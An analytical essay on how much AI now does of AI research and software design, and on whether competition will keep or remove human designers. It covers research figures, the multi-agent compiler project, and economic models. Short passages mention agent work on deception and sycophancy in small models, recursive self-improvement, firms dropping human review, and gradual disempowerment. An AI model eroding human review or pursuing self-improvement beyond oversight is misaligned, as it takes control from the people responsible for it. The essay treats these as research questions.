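Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share depends partly on what counts as code. Earlier in the year, The Next Web reported 80 percent in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder reported over 90 percent, a count that included scripts. These figures don't show who designed the software, because an engineer can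 make every important decision and have Claude write the code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more useful measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude carried the work forward while people supervised, so Campbell (2026) is right to put the verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

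The measure rates automation on a numbered scale that originated with Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The computer scientist Narayanan takes level 5 to mean full autonomy on a single task, and points out that it still stood at 0 percent in Anthropic's chart. Leading under supervision appears to be level 4.

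The ratings call for caution because Anthropic's own models produced them, and a model may rate work by another copy of itself too highly. But a constant bias would also have inflated the February figure, so it can't easily explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, which is probably real even if both figures are too high.

For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when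 other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

AI mostly produced this speedup by helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". A rough calculation supports this. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's central figures imply that AI, apart from other factors, makes research about 1.8 times as fast, so much of the gain must come from work that people still lead.

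Ordinary users divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject well, so knowledge was still useful to people who wrote little or no code. However, the sessions ended in April 2026, and they record only how people chose to work. Some of those people might have got equally good plans by asking Claude for them.

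### A proof with a human guide

On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way. That rule fails if √−5 is also allowed, because 6 is then both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A class group measures how badly the rule fails in a given number system. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different kinds of class groups should appear. For example, the size of the group should be divisible by 3 in about 44 percent of the systems built from the square root of a negative number.

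In the project described in Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents, which did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4. A computer checked the main theorems. Pagano already knew DeepMind's methods because he had worked on *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

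A person guiding such a project might choose which case to attempt, suggest a method, or tell the agents to drop an argument that isn't working. Some of these decisions would be harder to automate than others. A program could try ten methods at once and keep the one that works, so suggesting a method mainly saves computation. Choosing a case that is both within reach and worth proving requires an understanding of the whole field, which a proof checker can't provide.

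Automated checking can supply constant correction. The Decoder describes another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which a language model writes each step of a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A program checks the step and returns any error message to the model for its next attempt. People step in only at the end, when the logic is already sound, to confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant by the question.

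People also posed the problems, often long before AI systems worked on them. Google (2026) reports that its Teamwork system, in which agents collaborate and criticize one another for hours or days, solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. Human researchers had posed all seven. Paul Erdős made the unit distance conjecture in 1946, and an OpenAI model refuted it in May 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's result within weeks. A bank that wants a better company-research system has no equivalent to the precisely stated open problems that mathematicians have accumulated over decades.

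### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Anthropic researcher Carlini (2026) describes one such project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel over nearly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler for the programming language C. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

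There was no orchestrator. Each agent ran in a loop, picked a task, claimed it by saving a short note in a shared folder, and merged its changes with everyone else's. Carlini still made most of the decisions about the system that surrounded the agents:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What to build, and in which language | Carlini |
| How to measure success | Carlini, who collected and wrote the tests |
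| How agents share code and claim tasks | Carlini |
| Which agents have special roles | Carlini |
| Which task to do next | Each agent |
| How the compiler works inside | The agents |
| How to settle clashing edits | The agents |
| What to do when the whole team is stuck | Carlini |

The team got stuck on the Linux kernel. The earlier tests were hundreds of small programs, so each agent could work on a different failure. The kernel is one enormous program, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again.

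This is close to a pure example of multi-agent design. The agents could fix the bugs, but the work no longer divided into separate parts, and a person found a new way to divide it. Carlini also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, a kind of clutter that *SlopCodeBench* measured. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.

The project dates from February 2026, and its model is several releases old. Zarov and colleagues describe larger teams of Claude Opus 5.5 that have since formed their own layers of leaders, so a newer team might notice that sixteen agents were fixing the same bug and reorganize itself. The project also benefited greatly from GCC, which gave the correct answer for any file. A team writing a program that nobody had written before would have no such reference.

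### Where AI researchers beat people

If people still choose the problems and judge the results because AI is worse at both, AI should do worse than people on tests of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It measures the last two on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model.

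The person or model under test only described experiments. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single processor and reported back, so skill at programming could not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing. The researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and kept the best attempt as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

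for reaching the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. This is serious evidence that AI can do more than carry out other people's plans. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models' speed at reaching good results has improved faster than the results themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and the experts had to work without AI assistance.

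AI agents have also done well at AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In an earlier run that The Next Web describes, nine agents recovered 97 percent of a performance gap on a safety problem, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week.

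In both cases people had already identified the fault and found a way to measure it. In the company-research system, someone would first have had to suspect the calendars, which is the harder part.

### Where AI judgement is weak

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a different kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

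With 92 pairs, the score of a model that truly agrees with experts 60 percent of the time has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. The test therefore can't establish that the older model was better than guessing, or that newer models have become worse. It does give fairly good evidence that models fall short of people. As Jaffe and Sherburn note, *TASTE* scores models against experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out, so a high score wouldn't show that a model's judgments are right.

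In a METR study whose results don't rely on agreement about proposals, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations matters more here because deciding how to measure success is one of the designer's seven decisions.

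Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work in November and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So benchmarks can miss differences that an employer would care about.

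The models had weaknesses that would also hurt them in designing multi-agent systems. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes Anthropic's use of its own models as raters seem less reliable. But the gap between models and people varied by task, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor did.

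People may still be needed to find methods as well as to choose problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers by human researchers in four fields. The models were fairly good at finding the directions in which a field was moving, but worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach that somebody would pursue. A comparison with human papers could penalize originality, but expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals as less likely to succeed. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

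This seems to contradict *TasteVal*, where a model designed experiments better than experts did. The difference may be that the model in *TasteVal* saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, while a model in *IdeaTaste* had to propose an approach without trying it. If so, how work is divided between people and AI depends less on whether a decision is about goals or methods than on how soon someone can find out that it was wrong.

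By this reasoning, AI should already be good at deciding how many subagents a query needs, because it can test a rule on a thousand queries overnight. It should be worse at deciding which definitions a bank's agents should share for the next ten years, even though that is also a technical decision.

### Cheap checks can replace good judgement

AI doesn't need an expert's judgement if it can afford to be wrong more often. Suppose an expert's attempt at a problem costs $3,000 and succeeds one time in five. An AI attempt costs a thirtieth as much, $100, but succeeds one time in fifty. Someone also has to check every attempt to find out whether it worked:

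| Cost of each check | Expert's average cost per success | AI's average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| $100 | $15,500 | $10,000 |
| $222 | $16,110 | $16,100 |
| $500 | $17,500 | $30,000 |

Although the AI is ten times less likely to succeed, it is still cheaper whenever a check costs less than about $222. A proof checker or a set of software tests costs almost nothing to run. But METR's staff need hours to assess a new evaluation, and finding out whether a design stays easy to change takes years.

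This helps explain why AI can make discoveries in mathematics and still disappoint Epoch's staff. It also suggests that people could lose the remaining work if AI's judgement improved or if someone invented faster checks. For example, it usually takes a long time to find out how easy a design is to maintain. A simulation could test this in one night by putting the design through a hundred typical changes, though a person might have to decide which changes were typical.

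### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects researchers' remaining advantage to disappear soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave even odds of this happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

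The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and METR's assessment is similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures for research taste into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive substitution that assumes the recent trend will continue.

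If these forecasts are right, AI will very likely be able to design multi-agent systems too, because an AI that can replace the best AI researchers could design a team of research agents for a bank.

But most of the evidence comes from work with clear answers, where AI is already strongest. METR's doubling of pace refers to well-defined tasks, and *TasteVal* covers problems made easy to verify. A steep trend on such tasks could continue for a year and we still wouldn't know when AI will design an evaluation that METR wants to use. The forecasters reasonably reply that judgement may improve as models get better, even if nobody can train it directly. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64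 percent in April 2026. The November rerun of *TASTE* is evidence against the forecasters' view, but 92 pairs are too few to settle much.

Narayanan doubts the forecast for a different reason. He expects people to give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and still need people. Much integration work also falls between tasks. For example, nobody had been assigned to compare the finance agent's calendar with the lawsuit agent's.

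The weakness of this argument is that AI can also learn to specify tasks. Carlini's agents chose their own next tasks, and a trained orchestrator writes job descriptions for its specialists. The work between tasks may also keep shrinking as AI takes on larger tasks that include it. For example, when one agent writes the whole company report, its task includes comparing the two calendars.

### Taking the person out

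The 2026 projects show where people were involved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems of where they were needed. DeepMind had good reasons to use a mathematician as a guide even if the agents might have managed alone, since the company wanted a proof and one expert costs little compared with the computing. People may also stay involved because a manager trusts them, someone has to sign off on the work, or nobody has tried leaving them out.

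A direct test would repeat the same project without the person. Suppose agents prove 12 of 20 conjectures with a mathematician's guidance. If they prove 11 without it, they barely needed the mathematician. If they prove only 2, the guidance mattered a great deal, and researchers could then test whether a second model would guide them equally well. To run the same comparison on Carlini's compiler, researchers could give sixteen new agents the same tests, offer no help when they get stuck on the kernel, and see whether any of them thinks of using GCC. The result would apply only to the model tested, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each major release.

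A small human share of the work doesn't prove that people are dispensable, either. In a project with 100,000 lines of code, sixteen agents had been overwriting one another's work until Carlini changed the kernel test. A measure that counts lines or tasks would give that decision almost no weight.

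## Whether competition keeps or removes human designers

Suppose AI could design the company-research system as well as any person. A bank might still employ human designers because the law requires human supervisors or because its managers want to keep their authority. But a rival without them might lend faster or more cheaply and take the bank's customers. The designers' jobs would then depend on how much they slowed the bank down and how much it paid them.

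### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 10 days of human design. AI now does the other 90 days of work 50 times faster, in 1.8 days. The project then takes 11.8 days, about 8.5 times as fast as before. If AI also did the design 50 times faster, the project would take 2 days. As long as a person needs 10 days for the design, no improvement in AI can make the project more than 10 times as fast as it originally was.

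The designer's work now takes up 85 percent of the schedule. That makes the designer's time very valuable, because halving the design work would cut the project to 6.8 days, while doubling the AI's speed would only cut it to 10.9. It also makes the designer the part of the project most worth removing. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, describes how automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the rest, while automating all of them lowers it. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, credits Phil Trammell with the related point that high human wages are a reason to automate the work.

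The delay matters less the longer the firm will use the design. If the finished system earns $10,000 a day, waiting 9.8 extra days for a person costs $98,000, plus wages. Over two years, the system earns $7.3 million, so a human design that is 1.4 percent better makes up for the delay. If the firm replaces the system after 30 days, the human design has to be about 33 percent better. Competition should therefore remove people first from the parts of a harness that change every month, and last from the definitions that agents will share for years. Hanson expected a similar division, though his reason was that artificial code rots.

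Firms can also take a very long time to remove a costly human step. Telephone operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but that AT&T took nearly a century to automate the operators' job. Call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in the business. This is good evidence for Hanson's claim that tangled tasks resist automation, though the operators did eventually lose the work.

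### Why a firm might hire the worse designer

A person who is worse than AI at everything can still be worth hiring. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, and it depends on what each worker gives up to do a job:

| | Designs per hour | Tests per hour | Tests given up for one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each finished system needs one design and ten tests. Working alone, an AI finishes five systems an hour, spending half its time on designs and half on tests. If a person supplies one design an hour, the AI can do more testing, and together they finish 5.5 systems. If the person runs two tests an hour instead, they finish only 5.1. The person should therefore design, even though the AI designs ten times as fast.

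The wage may be tiny, however. The person's hour of design work saves the AI six minutes. If an hour of the AI's time costs $600, the firm will pay the person up to $60 an hour, but if it costs $20, the firm will pay at most $2.

The arrangement can also fail completely. If the AI needs more than six minutes to explain the project to the person and correct the design, it would do better alone. The firm also loses money if the human-designed system is worth less than half as much as the AI's, even when the designer works for free, because the AI could have produced half a system by itself in the six minutes it spends testing the human design.

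When computing is plentiful and the firm has 1,000 copies of the AI, it finishes 5,000 systems an hour without the person and 5,000.5 with them. If people had to make every design, the firm's one designer would limit it to one system an hour, and the extra computing would be useless. The economist Restrepo (2025) uses this reasoning in *We Won't be Missed* to explain why comparative advantage doesn't reserve essential work for people. An economy whose computing keeps growing can't rely on a fixed number of humans alone for an essential input, so AI has to produce that input too.

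Passing work between people and AI also takes time, and how much depends on the order of the steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last one. Suppose a designer can write the agents' shared definitions in 10 minutes and always gets them right. AI gets them right 90 percent of the time, and the designer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, so getting a correct set from AI takes the designer about 17 minutes on average (15/0.9). If this were the only step, the designer should do it.

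But AI then builds the system from the definitions. It succeeds 80 percent of the time, and each attempt again takes 15 minutes to check. If the designer writes the definitions, the job takes 10 + 15/0.8, or about 29 minutes of human time. If AI does both steps and the designer checks only the finished system, it takes 15/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 21 minutes. So the firm has AI write the definitions, even though the designer does that step better.

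Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on occupations. The steps AI does tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it also does the surrounding steps. But the order of the steps came from a language model, so the result depends on whether that order is right. The argument also assumes that the final check catches mistakes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39 percent of hidden defects, so a firm that saves eight minutes this way may be accepting many more mistakes than it knows.

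### What economists assume about integration

Economists who model a fully automated economy disagree about what will happen to human work, partly because they make different assumptions about how tasks fit together.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do.) As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. If there is no maximum, and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Wages can also collapse before machines do everything, if automation outpaces the building of new capital and leaves too many workers for the remaining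 tasks.

In this model, a formula combines the finished tasks into a product at no extra cost, so nobody has to notice that two agents use different calendars unless noticing is one of the tasks. Korinek and Suh would probably count it as one, since they break prompt engineering into older activities such as defining a desired output and evaluating the result. They see new jobs as new combinations of old tasks, which weakens the hope that new kinds of design work will keep people employed. Hanson would object that combining the tasks is the hard part.

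*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a less abrupt path to full automation. On this path, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run, but wages stagnate even as output grows explosively. Slow automation may therefore give designers more time but not better pay.

Integration matters much more in Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* because the qualities of the tasks multiply. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product depends on ten tasks, each done to a quality of 0.9, its overall quality is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If AI takes over nine of them at 0.99, the product's quality rises to about 0.82. Improving the remaining human task from 0.90 to 0.95 then adds about 0.05 to the product's quality, compared with about 0.02 before the automation. The person can also spend all their time on that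 task, which makes it easier to improve.

This model is encouraging for a human integrator, because one bad connection can ruin the work of many good agents, as the accounting-year mistake did. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses it to interpret a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. But Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more than ever but the firm also has a better alternative to the worker. And because the qualities of the tasks multiply, leaving the last task to a person lowers the quality of the whole product once AI does that task better.

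Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest. He suggests that decision making may be a bottleneck and that design, like literature and hospitality, may be supplementary. But designing the systems that run the economy seems closer to decision making, so AI would take it over. People could still do some of it, for a wage no higher than the cost of the computing AI would need to do the same work.

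That wage needn't be low. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could always set up a separate economy without AI. He adds that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, since the separate economy would have to compete with AI for them. Even if wages don't fall, labor's share of income approaches zero, because income from computing keeps growing and wages don't.

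Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question Restrepo's conclusions on several grounds. Shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth no matter what AI can do. Owners of AI systems might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Computing may also stay scarce, since yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013.

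Some of their evidence for a long delay is out of date. They pointed out that the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for the average person, but AI systems have since scored far higher. Thompson and his coauthors also estimate that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, which suggests that slower chips alone won't protect designers for long. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a permanent limit on computing could leave some essential physical work to people, but that would do little for designers, whose work is mental.

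The economist Luis Garicano is more optimistic about human work. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he argues that firms hire people for bundles of tasks, and that what matters is how much it costs to separate a task from its bundle. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, develops the idea formally. A bundle is strong when nobody can predict which task will come next, when doing one task makes a person better at another, or when it is hard to tell who caused a bad result. Online booking separated ticket sales from the rest of a travel agent's job, and employment fell more than 60 percent from its peak. The remaining agents do more planning, and their average earnings rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average.

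Integration looks like a strong bundle by all three tests. A designer can't predict which definitions will clash, learns about the agents' handoffs by dividing the work, and often can't trace a wrong percentage to one agent. Garicano also stresses authority. A construction contract won't specify what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so somebody has to decide, and whoever loses has to accept the decision. Coy's example, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, is rebuilding an organization around a new technology, which means changing tasks, pay and reporting lines together.

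A strong bundle keeps tasks together but doesn't require a person to do them. If AI could do everything an integrator does, a firm could replace the whole bundle at once without separating its tasks. Garicano answers that AI lacks the legal standing to make binding decisions, though he accepts that it could in principle acquire that standing. Until then, his argument is a stronger reason to keep people with authority than people with technical skill.

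Bundling may not protect many people, either. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a bank might keep one chief architect but dismiss the ten designers from whom it would have chosen a successor.

### Losing influence without a decision to remove anyone

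Competition can reduce the role of human designers even if no firm dismisses them. Suppose firms with human designers start with 90 percent of a market and grow by 5 percent a year, while firms without them start with the other 10 percent and grow by 15 percent a year. The market share of the firms with human designers falls to 48 percent after 25 years and to about 9 percent after 50.

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to society as a whole and called the result gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work. If AI replaces that work, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labor has less reason to protect their interests, and ideas can spread even if they harm the people who hold them. These changes reinforce one another even if no AI system tries to seize power. Nottingham notes that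 the paper's only chart follows one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which AI does every task and labor's share of income collapses.

For multi-agent systems, the process could begin when people skip checks to save time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while the cost of having experts verify it is rising. Firms under pressure then release unchecked work, and hidden risks build up. A bank might drop its human review of small design changes one year and of large ones the next. Each step would be reasonable given what the bank's competitors were doing.

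The best reply is that people could lose their work without losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people would still own the companies and the computers, so income from AI would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned income themselves, governments could tax it. The people running leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and reliably aligned AI could warn them in time. They are few enough that they could probably reach an agreement. The essay says everyone could still lose power even if alignment were solved, but its rough estimate is that this is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that letting well-aligned AI make decisions might be good for people, since human decision makers are often selfish or incompetent.

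This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to a designer who owns no shares. The objection also relies on a demanding idea of alignment. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the essay, argues that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved. The reply also expresses doubt that index funds and taxes would be enough to protect everyone, partly because it is hard to own a share of the whole economy.

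Another weakness is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence shrinks. A serious accident or a financial crisis could interrupt that progress and give people a chance to restore human review, provided some of them still had the skills to do it.

### Employed and necessary

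A person can have a job without being necessary. The designer who adds half a system an hour to a firm that makes 5,000 is employed, but the firm would make almost as many without them. Restrepo makes the same point about a whole economy. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed", even though many people would still have jobs.

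The reverse can also happen, because a firm pays for a designer only if the firm itself benefits. Suppose that each year a human reviewer costs a bank $300,000 and prevents design mistakes that would do $1 million of harm, $200,000 of it to the bank and $800,000 to companies wrongly refused loans. Dismissing the reviewer would save the bank $100,000 but cost the companies $800,000. A bank that kept the reviewer out of conscience would have higher costs than rivals that did not. If the law made banks pay for all the harm, dismissing the reviewer would cost the bank $700,000, and competition would favor keeping the job until AI could prevent the same mistakes for less.
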